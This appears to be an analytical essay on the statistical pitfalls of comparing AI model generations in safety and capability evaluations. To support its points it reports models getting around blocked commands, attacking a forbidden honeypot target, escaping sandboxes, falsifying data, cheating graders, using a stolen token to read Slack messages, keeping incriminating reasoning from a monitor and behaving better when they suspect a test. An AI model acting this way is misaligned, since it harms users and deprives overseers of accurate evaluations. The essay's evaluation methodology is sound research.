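If two models perform equally well on all 40 rows of a card and the developer tests each row at the 5% level, about two rows will show a significant difference by chance, on average one gain and one loss. If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A launch post that cites only the significant gain can therefore report that row's result accurately and still wrongly imply that the new model is better.

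The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of rows. With 40 rows, the margin becomes 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. The gain with 25 tasks won and 10 lost would then be smaller than its margin of 3.8 points. A developer that applied this strict standard to safety tests would miss many real declines. It is often better to name the few most important rows before running any tests, and to retest any other row that shows a surprising result.

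Counting wins is a poor substitute for checking whether each difference is larger than chance. In a hypothetical comparison by Miller, one model wins two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the loss is larger than chance, because that test has 5,000 questions. But a consistent pattern across many rows of a results table is good evidence of a real difference, even if no single row is significant. If 40 independent rows had no real change, about 20 should go up, and chance would almost never produce 33. Real rows aren't independent, since several may test the same coding skills, so the pattern is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

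OpenAI applies a significance test to one decline in the Astra card. It says that Astra generally improved on Sol in tests with image inputs and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This is better than leaving the decline unexplained, but OpenAI doesn't say in that passage whether the gains are significant, so some of them could also be due to chance.

The phrase also doesn't mean that the model is as safe as before. If the interval for the change ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1, the change would not be significant, but a serious decline would still be possible. A developer that wants to rule out such a decline should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then check that the interval excludes any larger loss. Gringras did this with a 2-point limit in the study of harnesses and safety scores.

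### The best of several settings

Testers often run a model at several effort levels, or test several checkpoints from its training, and report the highest score. That score is probably inflated by chance. If five settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. With ten equally good checkpoints, it will be about 1.5 points too high.

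This distorts the comparison if the developer reports the new model's best score from five settings but the old model's score from its only run, because the new model then gains those 1.2 points by chance. Most of the bias cancels if the developer reports the best of five effort settings for both models, as Anthropic does for FrontierCode 1.1. Opus 5's 6.9-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the main set therefore owes little to this kind of luck.

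On FrontierBench, Anthropic reports 44.4% at "xhigh" as Opus 5's best result and calls its 43% at maximum effort "within noise" of that. The two scores differ by about one of the benchmark's 74 tasks. Sol's 37.5% is also the best result Anthropic found for it, so at maximum effort Opus 5 would still lead by 5.5 points instead of 6.9. The summary table avoids the problem by using an outside tester's score of 43.3%.

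A developer can remove the bias by choosing the setting on practice tasks and then testing the model with that setting on the real ones. Developers have less reason to do this when testing for dangerous abilities, because reporting the highest score errs on the side of caution.

### What the developers report

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of hostile prompts. The card's HealthBench table has no intervals, though some of its differences are as small as 0.1 points. In another table, the rate at which a model got around restrictions falls from 0.4% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra, but the table doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 500 runs per model, that would be two cases for Sol and none for Astra.

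Anthropic averages most of the capability scores in the Opus 5 card over five trials, but its summary table gives no intervals. Readers can't calculate a margin of error from the number of trials alone, because they also need to know how much the results varied. The table also lacks the paired differences that Miller recommended in his paper nearly two years earlier. Anthropic does give 95% intervals for its ratings of the model's apparent wellbeing, which come from about 3,200 automated investigations. It calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing from the results at random and measuring how much the average changes. The investigations use about 1,600 sets of instructions twice each, so the draws should keep each pair together, but Anthropic doesn't say in the caption whether they do.

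Results from small groups are imprecise, as an exercise in the Mythos 5.2 system card shows. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic as reporting that 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The simple formula gives 81% plus or minus 19 points, a range that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 57% to 93%. Graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but the quoted passage gives no interval for either estimate. The passage also mentions teams, and if teammates shared their work, their opinions wouldn't be independent.

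Google describes its approach more briefly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* says that "to reduce variance, we average over multiple trials for smaller benchmarks", but the sentence doesn't give the number of trials or name the benchmarks. Most of the figures for rival models come from those models' developers, which usually rules out a paired comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to a separate page for methods.

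### Significant and important

A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it may still be too small to matter. Anthropic used an automated tool to label the emotional tone of about 40,000 conversations per model on its chat site. The tool labelled 3.8% of Opus 5's conversations as negative, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8. If the conversations are independent, the difference is more than five standard errors, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it. Whether a difference of 0.7 percentage points matters may depend more on the quality of the models' work than on their mood, since nearly all the negative conversations involved failed tasks.

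In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI calls the model "significantly" more robust and "significantly" safer but gives no statistical test there, so readers should take the word in its everyday sense rather than its statistical one.

The ends of the interval are more useful to a buyer than whether the difference is significant. In the invented example with 25 tasks gained and 10 lost, the interval for the true gain runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If the new model costs twice as much and is worth that only with a gain of at least two points, the buyer still doesn't know whether to switch, even though the result is significant, because the interval includes gains both below and above two points.

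A difference can also matter before it is statistically significant. Suppose an old model breaks into one of 50 well-defended systems, and a new one breaks into the same system and three more. If the models were equally capable, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that the new model is more dangerous. It would still be reckless for the developer to assume it isn't and release it when they could run more tasks first.

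## Can safety and behaviour scores be compared across generations?

Safety scores can mislead even when a test is large and both models take it under identical conditions. Developers often build these tests from cases that an earlier model handled badly, which puts that model at a disadvantage. A newer model may also recognise more often that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

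### Tests built from old failures

OpenAI uses at least three test sets built around the weaknesses of earlier models in the GPT-6 Astra card. Its production benchmarks use conversations that its existing models were handling badly. For its static jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote prompts intended to make past GPT models give harmful help. Its factual error test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the jailbreak prompts are "expected" because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

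Developers have a good reason to collect failures. If a model fails in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one failure, which is too few to measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the company's production benchmarks alongside an older set on which OpenAI's recent models were already close to perfect.

But selecting failures can create a gain from nothing. Suppose two models each fail 10% of 10,000 prompts, and the developer keeps only the 1,000 that the old model failed. These are the failure rates on the resulting test, with invented numbers:

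| How the failures arise | Old model, original answers | Old model, rerun | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model always fails its own 1,000 prompts, chosen independently | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Both models fail half the time, at random, on the same 2,000 hard prompts | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Both models always fail the same 1,000 prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two models are equally safe in every row. In the first row, the new model appears to fail a tenth as often, and rerunning the old model doesn't correct this because it fails the same prompts again. In the second, the old model was unlucky on the prompts the developer kept, so rerunning it removes the bias. OpenAI says its baselines come from the latest versions of older models, so it has probably removed most of the bias caused by luck, but the bias from prompts the older models consistently fail remains.

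A test made of old failures also can't detect new ones. In the first row, the new model fails 900 prompts that the old model handled well, and the test contains none of them. The developer could fix this by also testing a random sample of the 9,000 prompts that the old model passed. The new model's overall failure rate is then

10% × (its failure rate on old failures) + 90% × (its failure rate on old passes)

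which comes to 10%, the same as the old model's. This works for conversations, which a developer can sample from its logs. It is much harder for jailbreaks, because there is no natural population of attacks to sample from.

The bias grows if the developer also trains the new model on the kinds of cases it tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks built around situations in which earlier reasoning models had often deceived users, such as broken tools and missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On tests of similar situations, the deception rate fell from 61% for the older model, o3, to 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% when images were missing. On AbstentionBench, a test built by outside researchers, the share of questions with no proper answer that the model declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The tests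 measure somewhat different things, but the difference in gains is what one would expect if much of the improvement was in the situations OpenAI had targeted.

### Held-out attackers and tests built after training

OpenAI took half the prompts in each static jailbreak test from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data, to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. High refusal rates on that half are good evidence that the training carries over to other attackers. But the selection of prompts still disadvantages older models, because OpenAI describes all the prompts as coming from attackers aimed at past models.

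Adaptive attackers are a better remedy. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers probe a model, read its answers and change their approach, so each model faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. A model passes only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. Astra also did better than the earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. The attackers were developed from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so they may be best at finding the kinds of weakness OpenAI already knew about.

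The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on the models, using instructions hidden in documents, web pages and other material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April 2026, before Astra came out, so this test may favour Astra in the same way as the static jailbreaks. OpenAI says the Astra version had safeguards enabled, but doesn't say in that passage whether Sol did.

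OpenAI built two other tests after it finished training Astra. In one, a second model has blocked a command in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the tested model has to decide what to do next. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. In the other, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. Astra can't have been trained on either test, but the selection problem could still affect them, because a developer who has watched Sol misbehave will naturally write tests about what Sol did.

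In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test of offensive hacking. OpenAI then built a honeypot test from some of the hardest problems in that benchmark, planting a second, easier target in the surrounding test software, where the model had no permission to go. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match this test, although it did penalise cheating elsewhere. The result is strong evidence that Astra avoids a failure OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence that it is free of new ones. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

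### A smaller gain with the confirmation policy

The instructions given to a model can change the size of a safety gain, just as a harness can change the size of a capability gain. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and ask the user for approval.

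| Outcome and setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 31.2 |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.1 |
| Data leaks, no policy | 14.1% | 4.3% | 9.8 |
| Data leaks, with policy | 8.8% | 4.5% | 4.3 |

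The policy lowers Sol's overall rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by only 0.4. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra probably already has much of the caution that Sol gets from the instructions. Both comparisons are fair, but they apply to different customers. The policy is on by default for users, so someone who switches from Sol to Astra in the standard product can expect something closer to the five-point drop. A company that builds its own agent without these instructions may see a drop closer to 15 points. (The test is deliberately hard, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary office work.)

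The policy also changes one ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna does slightly worse than Sol without the policy (19.7% against 18.8%) and slightly better with it (7.2% against 8.0%), although differences this small may be due to chance.

OpenAI's deception tests leave out instructions that its products include to discourage deception. At maximum effort, Sol misreported its work on coding tasks about four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was missing, it failed to disclose this about ten times as often. If the missing instructions help Sol more than Astra, as the confirmation policy does, the gaps will be smaller in the finished product. Running both models with the product's usual instructions would test this.

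### When the newer model notices more tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score depends partly on how often it notices. Where a is the share of tests it notices,

observed misbehaviour = a × (rate when it notices) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the tests they don't recognise as tests and 2% of those they do. The old model recognises 20% of the tests and misbehaves in 8.4% overall, while the new one recognises 60% and misbehaves in 5.2%. Misbehaviour appears to have fallen by 38%, but both models would misbehave 10% of the time in real use if neither suspected it was being tested.

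Models' awareness of being tested seems to be rising. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus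 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious omission because readers can't adjust a safety score using only the share of tests that the model noticed.

Anthropic also ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. In the audits, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 showed almost the same awareness of being tested, so awareness is unlikely to explain most of the more than sixfold difference between them, unless they recognised the sandbox tests at very different rates.

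A small experiment gives a more direct estimate of the effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that they could complete by cheating, and in half the comparison added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 |
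| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 |

The newer model's advantage doubles when both models are told they are in a test. In real work, the advantage could be smaller than 23 points if Fable 5.2 recognised some of the tests without being told. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment and calls the result tentative. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and peralice suspects it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

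Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty with Astra. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at maximum. Because of this awareness and the three-day testing period, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5, which voiced awareness in 27.7% of samples at xhigh.

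Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can get hurt, the test overstates the danger. The institute warns against assuming this, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly declared that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their permitted scope.

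### What can be corrected for awareness

A developer can limit a comparison to tasks on which neither model voices awareness of being tested. This is easy if the developer keeps both models' reasoning, but the remaining tasks may be unusual because they are probably the most realistic ones. Models can also recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought (its written reasoning) and is less likely to write incriminating information there. A count of voiced awareness may therefore miss more cases in the newer model, which makes the count hard to compare across generations.

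For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tried to remove the model's awareness of being tested by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious situations, as described in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model voiced this awareness much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for only part of the improvement over them. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on a similar intervention.

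Suppressing the new model's awareness of being tested is the closest thing to a real correction, because it estimates how the model behaves when it doesn't notice the test. A proper comparison between generations would require doing the same to the older model. Outsiders usually can't do this for either model, since it requires access to the weights. Suppression may also leave some awareness in place or disturb other behaviour, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

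More realistic tests should help, but the next generation may recognise a test that the last one didn't. OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded. On such tests, a lower rate of misbehaviour than the previous model's is only weak evidence of progress.

### Changing graders and revised tests

AI models grade many of these tests, and a change of grader can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose two models each break the rules in 1% of their answers, and the grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers (invented numbers again). Each model gets a violation rate of about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false. If the developer then switches to a grader that still catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags only 0.5% of acceptable answers, the rate falls to about 1.4%. Comparing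 the new model's 1.4% with the old model's published 2.9% would make it look as if violations had halved. Regrading the old model's saved answers with the new grader avoids this mistake and takes little work.

OpenAI checked its GPT-5 factuality grader against people, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This supports using the grader, but with disagreement on 25% of claims, a small difference between models could depend on whether the grader or people scored them.

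When a flag is disputed, someone has to read the answers. Some of Fable 5.2's harmlessness scores fell, and thezvi suspects that the model is often right and the scoring criteria are wrong. peralice had a similar suspicion about runs marked as cheating, until a closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

Developers may also change what they count as safe. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic argues a model could get an excellent refusal score by declining every question about suicide, and so fail people in crisis. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training models to refuse towards training them to give whatever safe help they can. An old refusal rate is therefore a poor baseline for a new rate of safe answers. In the Astra card, OpenAI also tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour instead of six, so an earlier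 card's total may be lower only because it covered fewer categories.

When a test uses simulated people, the scores also depend on the AI that plays them. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an AI auditor talks with the model and tries to draw out bad conduct. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. The auditor responds to what each model says, so two models don't face the same conversation. A better auditor may also push harder or invent a more believable story. If the auditor changes between cards, the developer has to rerun the older model with the new auditor to make the scores comparable.

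OpenAI similarly uses simulated users to test responses to mental health problems, and reports the share of the model's messages that are safe. Its standard tests judge only the final reply. These measures can give very different impressions. If 98% of a model's messages are safe and its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one unsafe message. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic has called for more testing over several turns. Such tests are closer to real use, but their results can't extend a series of scores from single-prompt tests.

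OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests on September 22, within three weeks of launch. It put the new results in an appendix and left the original ones in the main text. Readers can't directly compare a later model's score on the updated tests with Astra's score in the main text, because the tests are different. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the updated tests would also require Sol's results on them. The change log doesn't explain what OpenAI changed, so readers can't tell from it whether the tests became harder.

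OpenAI had already changed its account of the results on September 9. It removed a plot comparing measures of how models reason about grading and monitoring, and added more about the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" without mentioning evaluation awareness. The current card makes the same claim but refers to the limits that evaluation awareness introduces. Someone who read only the launch-day version would have had too much confidence in the claim.

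### Replaying real tasks

A developer can avoid many of these problems by giving both models the same real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. For each one, it kept the conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each write that turn in the product's usual harness. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. OpenAI's monitor then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

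| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received about 53% fewer severe flags than Sol, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the flags were independent. OpenAI chose the tasks without regard to Sol's past failures, so this comparison is much fairer than one based on those failures. It can also reveal new problems, such as Astra searching for credentials more often than Sol despite receiving fewer flags overall. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

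The replay still isn't fully realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the genuine trajectory from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate of test awareness was only 0.76% in the original traffic, although that traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the result.

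The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chain of thought, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. This matters less for actions such as deleting data, which are visible without the reasoning, than for quietly doing poor work on purpose. People could roughly estimate how much the monitor missed by examining a sample of unflagged actions from both models without seeing the reasoning.

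Replaying one turn also can't show how a model goes off course over several hours, because other models wrote the earlier turns. Employees gave these tasks to older models, and people may trust a more capable model with longer jobs and wider permissions. OpenAI recommends using the results mainly to judge risk inside the company, since customers use its models differently. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, even a perfect monitor would probably find no such behaviour in 54,218 tasks.

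Live trials avoid simulation. For GPT-5, OpenAI compared a fixed test of sycophancy with early trials on real ChatGPT traffic. The main model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's on the fixed test. In the live trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The measures differ, but the fixed test predicted the change fairly well. However, live trials expose real users to whatever the new model does. That may be acceptable when testing for sycophancy, but it would be reckless when testing whether a model deletes people's data more often than its predecessor.

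## What safety decisions rest on comparison with an earlier model?

A company that has already judged one model safe enough can argue that a new model is safe enough too if it is no more capable, and leave out some of the testing. Anthropic argued this way in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which it describes as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. It had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk, the danger that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions, as very low. Anthropic saw no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5 and didn't think the model's ability to act covertly weakened the case, so it rated the risk as very low again.

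The argument is sound if the first assessment was right, the new model is no more capable in the ways that matter for that risk and no more inclined to do harm, and people will use it under similar safeguards and on a similar scale. Opus 5 doesn't quite meet the last condition. Its classifiers let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, while Fable 5's classifiers block this. Opus 5 is also cheaper to run, so people may use it more. Anthropic tested Opus 5's cyber abilities separately, so the decision about cyber safeguards didn't depend on overall capability alone.

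If the first assessment is wrong, the mistake carries over to every later model that a developer clears by comparison. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it. Most of the autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR explains in an updated version of the review. METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace researchers. Anthropic had already made a broader argument of this kind in 2025, when it extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

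### When weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Weak elicitation makes a new model look worse in a launch table, but it helps the developer argue that the model is no more dangerous than a reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and the new model scores 58% with careless prompts but would score 66% with good ones. The developer would conclude that the new model is slightly less dangerous and would have no commercial reason to look for the missing eight points.

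Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, the test of building software attacks, illustrate how a small choice in test setup can change a comparison. In half the runs, the harness prompted a model to keep trying if it gave up early. Opus 5 reached an average of 10.14 of the test's 16 milestones with this prompt and 9.62 without it, while Mythos 5 reached 10.80 with it. Anthropic treated both models alike, and the gap with the prompt was 0.66 milestones. If only Mythos 5 had received the prompt, the gap would have been 1.18. Opus 5 also built fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5, 99 against 132 in 410 attempts each, which supports Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 is the weaker attacker.

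The evidence on biology is weaker. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests, including a set of virology questions with images (0.59 against 0.56, where experts average 0.22). Anthropic had already found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, which left little margin for a stronger model. It still concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in biology, and for that reason ran no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

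One reason was a 24-hour exercise with a $10,000 budget, in which a model had to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and nothing in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time.

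Anthropic also had somewhat better evidence from an RNA design task, with eight attempts per model. When both models could learn from graded reports of earlier attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one. But a team that wanted results from Opus 5 would interrupt it and tell it to stop checking, and these runs don't show how well it would do with that help. Trials with people would have been a good way to find out, but Anthropic skipped them because it had already reached the conclusion they would have tested. For the automated tests, Anthropic reported the best score from any snapshot, which errs on the side of caution. In the protein exercise, however, it used an early snapshot as evidence of what the model couldn't do, which could understate the model's abilities.

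### The European Union's version of the argument

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes this kind of comparison. Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The version published in July 2025 lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. The main benefit to the company is that it then doesn't have to use independent external evaluators for that risk.

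The company must know the reference model well and must have put it through the full risk assessment, unless that model was on the market before the Code came out. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards likely to raise the risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

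The outcome depends heavily on how large a margin counts as negligible. An equally capable model would score higher than the reference on about half the benchmarks by chance. With no margin, it would pass all of ten independent benchmarks about once in a thousand tries. A generous margin, though, could let a clearly stronger model pass. Lightweight benchmarks are also the most likely to be saturated, and two models that both score 97% will look equally safe even if their other capabilities differ.

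Anthropic makes its argument about Opus 5 under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, not this provision of the Code. Under the Code, it would have had to explain why Opus 5's higher scores on some biology tests didn't matter.

### Joining generations when the tests change

A developer can compare a new model with its reference directly only while both can take the same useful tests. Over several generations the old tests become saturated and new ones replace them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, joins the scores with a form of item response theory in which each test has a slope as well as a difficulty:

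expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the test and s is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The same formula can be turned round:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = s × (C − D)

In the following invented example, two of four models took both tests. The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, so we set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

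| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2024 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| 2025 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| 2026 | – | 88% | 3 |

The old test gives the first three capabilities directly. The 2025 model scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2. The 2024 model is one unit less capable and scores 12%, which makes the left side of the second formula −2, so the slope must be 2. The 2026 model scores 88%, which makes the left side +2, so its capability is one unit above the difficulty, at 3. The 2026 model never took the old test, but by the same formula it would score about 95%.

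This works only because two models took both tests. If only the 2024 model had taken both, its 12% score would fit either a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2 or a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. The 2026 model's capability would be 3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The link is also fragile when a model scores near the top of a test. If the 2025 model had scored 95% on the old test instead of 88%, perhaps because it had seen some of the answers in training, the estimate for the 2026 model would jump from 3 to about 4.9. Using a better harness on only one of the tests, or having a fallback model answer on only one, would distort the link in the same way. If the new test measures a different kind of ability, the two linking models may rank in the opposite order on it, and no single capability scale will fit both tests. A real index uses dozens of tests, so a mistake on one matters much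 less, but mistakes that affect many tests in the same direction don't average out.

### Anthropic's index and the pace of research

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from internal test results, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch's. It sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130 points. Each new edition refits the whole index, so older models' scores shift slightly. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on 67, a difference Anthropic rightly describes as statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 therefore had the highest score Anthropic had measured, even though Anthropic called it no more capable than Fable 5.

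That doesn't show that Opus 5 is no more capable, because its 95% interval runs from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic calculates these intervals from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results vary less than results from a fresh selection would. If the index behaves roughly like an average, the intervals are about half as wide as they should be for generalising to other benchmarks.

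An overall score can also miss the ability that matters. In August, Anthropic reported on an unreleased model it calls Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. A developer that relied on the overall index could have cleared Model 2 as barely different from its predecessor.

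Anthropic also uses the index to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. It fits a line through the scores of its frontier models over time and divides the slope by that of an earlier period. If scores rose by 12 points a year in the earlier period and rise by 24 now, the ratio is 2. The ratio depends on which models count as frontier models, but not on where the scale starts or how large its units are. Although Opus 5 nominally had a record score, Anthropic left it out of the calculation because it didn't consider it a frontier model. It had also left out Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

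A change of slope is hard to distinguish from a one-time jump until some time has passed. In this invented example, a company had been gaining one point a month and had reached 150:

| Months later | Jump of 6 points, then the old pace | Twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 | 156 |
| 6 | 162 | 162 |
| 9 | 165 | 168 |
| 12 | 168 | 174 |

The two explanations, a one-time jump and a change of slope, predict the same score at six months and differ by three points at nine, less than the usual error on a single model. In July, Anthropic interpreted Opus 5's position above the old trend as no further change from what it had seen with Mythos Preview, but called the evidence inconclusive. By November it had changed its mind, writing in the Mythos 5.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, that the trend is now "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump" it had reported before.

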